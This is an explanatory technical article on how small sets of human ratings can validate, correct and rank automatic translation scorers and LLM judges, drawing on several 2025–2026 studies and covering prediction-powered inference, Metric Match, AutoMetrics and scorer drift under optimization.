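The labelled translations should come from the two systems the team is comparing, because ratings of other systems would not reveal that the scorer overrates a system tuned to it. The team should draw the source texts at random from those it needs to translate, and have people rate both systems' translations of each text. Some texts are harder to translate than others, and this pairing cancels much of that variation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared the paired design with rating the two systems on different texts. On six WMT data sets, the unpaired design raised the variance of the estimated difference between two systems by 16% to 181% on average.

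Raters should score the new texts using the protocol on which the decision will depend. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that a correction from one domain may not fit another, even when the rubric stays the same. They compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations. For safety with irreversible actions, the average human score was 4.0 to 6.1 times the judges' average in telecommunications, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times in retail. Multiplying the judges' scores by 1.5 would roughly correct them in retail but leave them far too low in telecommunications. The ratios use one annotator's averages, but two other annotators also gave the telecommunications conversations high safety scores.

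Repeated ratings help the team tell a poor scorer from noisy labels. In the same study, the three annotators' average scores differed by 11% of their mean on whether the agent got key details right. Their averages differed by 77% of their mean on whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. A judge's low agreement with one annotator on the second criterion would therefore be weak evidence against the judge.

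Rating every translation twice, though, gives a less precise average for the same number of ratings. Suppose single ratings have a variance of 400 and a reliability of 0.25, so that 300 of the variance is noise, and the team can collect 120 ratings. If 120 translations are rated once each, the variance of the average is 400/120 = 3.3. If 60 translations are rated twice each, it is (100 + 300/2)/60 = 4.2. The team should therefore have most translations rated once and a random subset rated twice.

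The same labels should also serve to test a trivial baseline that the scorer has to beat, such as always preferring the longer translation.

### What 50 or 100 labels can establish

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise. The usual approximation converts an observed correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n labels. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval.

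| Observed correlation | 50 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

With 50 labels and an observed correlation of 0.5, the team can rule out a useless scorer but can't tell a mediocre one from a good one. The team would also struggle to show that the scorer has got worse. If the correlation was 0.5 on 100 news translations last year and is 0.3 on 100 medical translations this year, the difference is not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the team would need about 280 labels from each year.

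These intervals assume independent translations and roughly normal scores. If several translations share a source text, or most have no errors, the true uncertainty may be larger.

### Correcting the scorer instead of certifying it

A team that only wants to know which of two systems is better doesn't need a precise correlation. It can combine its labels with the scorer's grades by a method called prediction-powered inference, which Gao and colleagues adapted to comparing translation systems. Suppose the team has 10,000 source texts and translations of each by systems A and B. People rate both translations of 100 randomly chosen texts, and the scorer grades everything on the same scale from 0 to 100. The team then proceeds as follows:

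1. For every text, it subtracts the scorer's grade for B from its grade for A. On the 9,900 unlabelled texts, A leads by an average of 4 points.
2. On the 100 labelled texts, it calculates the same difference from the human ratings and from the scorer's grades. People put A ahead by 2 points and the scorer by 5, so the average gap between them is −3.
3. It adds the gap to the first average, which gives A a lead of 4 − 3 = 1 point.

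The result is lower than the raters' average of 2 because the scorer gave A a larger lead on the labelled texts than on the rest. This suggests the labelled texts happened to suit A.

The general formula gives the scorer a weight w. Let d be the human difference between A and B on a text and f the scorer's difference. With L labelled and U unlabelled texts, the estimate is

w × (average of f on unlabelled texts) + (average of d − wf on labelled texts)

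A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. On average over random samples, the estimate equals

w E(f) + E(d) − w E(f) = E(d)

The scorer's contribution cancels out however bad the scorer is, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, provided the labelled texts are a random sample of the target set. If the team labels only the texts with the lowest scores, the average score of those texts differs from the average across the target set, and the terms no longer cancel.

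A bad scorer can still add noise. The variance of the estimate is

w² var(f)/U + var(d − wf)/L

and the weight that minimizes it is

w = cov(d, f) / ((1 + L/U) var(f))

If ρ is the correlation between d and f, the variance with this weight is

(var(d)/L) × (1 − ρ² U/(L + U))

Suppose d and f in the example each have a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The best weight is then just under 0.5.

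| Method | A's estimated lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 10,000 texts | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| People alone, 100 texts | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Combined, weight 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Combined, best weight | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With a weight of 1, the scorer adds about as much noise as it removes. With the best weight it helps, but the team still can't say with confidence that A is better. The scorer alone seems far more precise only because its standard error leaves out its bias.

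Gao and colleagues measured how misleading such precision can be. They repeatedly sampled from the WMT data and treated the average of all the human ratings as the truth. The 95% confidence intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a prompted judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

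When unlabelled texts greatly outnumber labelled ones, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so 100 labels give the same precision as 100/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. That is equivalent to about 110 labels at a correlation of 0.3, 133 at 0.5 and 196 at 0.7. The relevant correlation is between score differences, and it is usually lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. Averaged over scorers and pairs of systems, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 in the six data sets, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores.

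Label noise also limits the gain. If the human differences have a reliability of 0.25, the attenuation formula caps any scorer's correlation with them at 0.5, so 100 labels combined with a scorer can give at most the precision of about 133 labels alone.

Very small samples create another problem because the team must estimate the best weight and the variance from the same few labels. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between equally good systems with 20 labelled texts. The standard significance test declared a difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test like the one behind soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) stayed close to 5%. The permutation test assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. They were in the simulation, but they may not be if one system makes rare but serious errors.

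### Ranking scorers by the labels they save

If 100 labels with a scorer are equivalent to 133 without it, the scorer saves 33 of 133 labels, or 25%, which is again ρ². Gao and colleagues propose averaging this figure over all pairs of systems to measure a scorer's usefulness. In their resampling tests, scorers that ranked higher on this measure saved more labels, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the six data sets.

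The savings were modest. The best scorer saved 18.6% of labels on English to Chinese in 2023, 15.5% on English to German in 2022 and 9.3% on Chinese to English in 2022. A 15% saving would spare a team that needs 1,000 labels 150 ratings, or about two hours of work, since a segment typically took 49 seconds under MQM in the ESA study.

The scorers also ranked in a different order than usual. The table shows five of the 34 scorers on the 2023 English-to-Chinese data, ranked by SPA and by labels saved.

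| Scorer | SPA | Rank by SPA | Labels saved | Rank by labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.925 | 4 | 18.6% | 1 |
| GEMBA-MQM, prompted | 0.919 | 8 | 9.0% | 17 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.773 | 25 | 12.3% | 11 |
| Random-sysname | 0.598 | 33 | 0.1% | 34 |
| Prism-src | 0.549 | 34 | 7.4% | 22 |

Random-sysname, a control whose scores depend only on the system's name and chance, beat Prism-src on SPA but saved almost no labels. Prism-src ranked the systems badly, but it could still detect some of the texts on which one system did unusually well or badly against another. That is enough to save labels, because the human ratings correct its average. On English to German in 2022, COMET-20 ranked first by SPA but only tenth by labels saved.

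A scorer that consistently overrates one system can therefore be a poor choice by itself but useful alongside human ratings. Gao and colleagues found that the new ranking resembles segment-level rankings more than system-level ones. They also warn that saving labels doesn't show that a scorer agrees with human raters. The saving depends on the squared correlation, which loses the sign, so a scorer that reliably gave worse translations higher scores would also save labels.

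A team can't choose a scorer this way from only a few labels. With n labels, the squared correlation of a useless scorer averages 1/(n − 1), so the scorer would seem to save about 5% with 20 labels and 2% with 50. This error is negligible in the six data sets, which each have at least 1,098 labelled texts. But they cover only translation, and the savings could differ for summaries or chatbot replies.

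### Choosing which outputs to label

Random selection can produce an unrepresentative sample, especially when the budget is small. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to find a better one. Their aim is to estimate how well a language-model judge agrees with people, and the method works as follows:

1. The judge and several other models grade all the outputs.
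2. A program calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models over the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size people can afford to label, and calculates the same agreement within each.
4. People label the subset whose value comes closest to that of the full set, and the judge's agreement with them on this subset is the estimate.

Suppose the judge's agreement with the other models is 0.70 over all outputs, and 0.55, 0.72 and 0.81 in three subsets. The method picks the second subset because 0.72 is closest to 0.70. It assumes that if a subset misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models, it probably also misrepresents the judge's agreement with people.

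Unell and colleagues tested this method with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical texts, among others. They limited each set to 300 outputs and labelled between 5 and 50 of them. On average, the method's estimates of agreement between judges and humans were 18.7% closer to the value for all 300 outputs than estimates from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, this would save $1,041.67.

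Metric Match lowers the average error, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and in about half of them when people labelled 50 outputs. A team runs its check only once, so its chance of getting a better estimate than with random selection is little more than even. The lower average error may come from avoiding some of the worst samples.

Unell and colleagues accept some bias to get a smaller typical error. The labels their method selects are not the random sample that prediction-powered inference requires. The method can also fail when the language models it uses share a weakness. Three translation scorers gave high scores to fluent Russian when the translation should have been in Kazakh. If every model in the group made the same mistake, their agreement would not help find a sample that reveals it.

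### Building a scorer from about 80 labels

A team might instead use its labels to build a new scorer. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for tasks that have no established scorer. By default, a language model writes 17 candidate judges from the task description and the labelled examples. Most of them grade one criterion or follow a rubric. The program adds candidates from a collection of 48 existing scorers, and a search narrows the combined pool to 30.

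A regression then combines the candidates. It standardizes their scores and looks for the weights w that make the combined score vary most closely with the human labels y:

maximize cov(Xw, y)², with the squares of the weights adding up to 1

Each column of X holds one candidate's scores. The solution weights each candidate in proportion to its correlation with the labels. The program keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, refits the regression, and drops any newly written judge with a negative weight.

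The table compares the result with a judge given the original instructions for human annotators. The values are Kendall's tau with human labels, for two underlying models.

| Task | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
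| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though several differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Ryan and colleagues describe it as the best option regardless of the underlying model, but the GPT-4o-mini version was useless on travel plans. Their headline gain of up to 33.4% doesn't follow from these values, since the improvement on product descriptions is 40% with one model and 107% with the other.

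This method's results levelled off at about 80 labels in tests on three of the tasks, but agreement with people could still be low at that point, as it was on code completion. The team would also need a second batch of labels for testing, because it would have already used the first 80 to fit the regression.

When a program chooses among many candidate scorers, there is a serious risk that it will pick one that correlates with the human labels only by chance. With 80 labels, the strongest correlation among 48 useless, independent scorers would typically be about 0.27, positive or negative. With 20 labels, it would be about 0.54. For this reason, AutoMetrics by default uses only newly written judges when it has fewer than 80 labels.

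Ryan and colleagues also warn that labels from too few sources can produce scorers that reflect peculiarities of the data instead of quality. In their case study, they ran an airline-assistance agent eight times on each of 25 tasks, which gave them 200 labelled runs but only 25 different situations. If runs of the same task correlate at 0.8, the 200 runs provide only as much information as about 30 independent runs (200/(1 + 7 × 0.8)). A scorer could then learn which tasks are easy instead of what good assistance looks like. The researchers advise collecting varied data and having experts remove implausible criteria. They also found that a scorer built with one language model worked less well when another model ran it, so a scorer should be rebuilt and rechecked when its underlying model is replaced.

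### When the labels measure the wrong thing

All three methods take the human labels as the standard. If raters see one sentence at a time and miss inconsistencies between sentences, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of a rating that leaves out these errors. More labels collected the same way make the estimate more precise but still leave them out. The labels in the code-completion task record whether programmers accepted a suggestion, so a scorer fitted to them learns to predict acceptance, and programmers sometimes accept code that contains a bug.

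A team can look for such problems by checking whether the labels predict other measures of quality, such as editing time or specialists' reviews of a few complete documents. If these measures contradict the labels, the team should change the instructions before paying for more labels.

### When the scorer becomes a target

A correction also goes out of date once developers optimize a system against the scorer. In the earlier example, suppose A's true lead is 1 point but its lead on the scorer is 4, so the correct adjustment is −3. A's developers then use the scorer to choose among many candidate translations, which raises A's lead on the scorer to 9 points and its true lead to 3. The old adjustment would give a lead of 6, twice the true value. Fresh ratings of A's new output would, on average, give the correct adjustment of −6.

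A scorer can remain useful when an agent is optimized against it. Ryan and colleagues used their automatically built scorer to improve the instructions of the airline agent, whose success they could verify independently. On 25 new tasks, the agent succeeded on 60% with its original instructions and 72% with instructions optimized against the scorer. Optimizing against the verified outcomes gave 68%, but the two optimized results are too uncertain to rank. The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, and training a model against the scorer for much longer could expose weaknesses that this test did not.

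The developers could measure the improvement because each task had a verifiable result. Translation quality can't be verified this way, so a team that optimizes against its scorer needs new human ratings of a random sample from each new version of the system. The team must also re-estimate the scorer's weight, because optimization can change how closely differences between the scorer's scores follow differences between the raters' scores.
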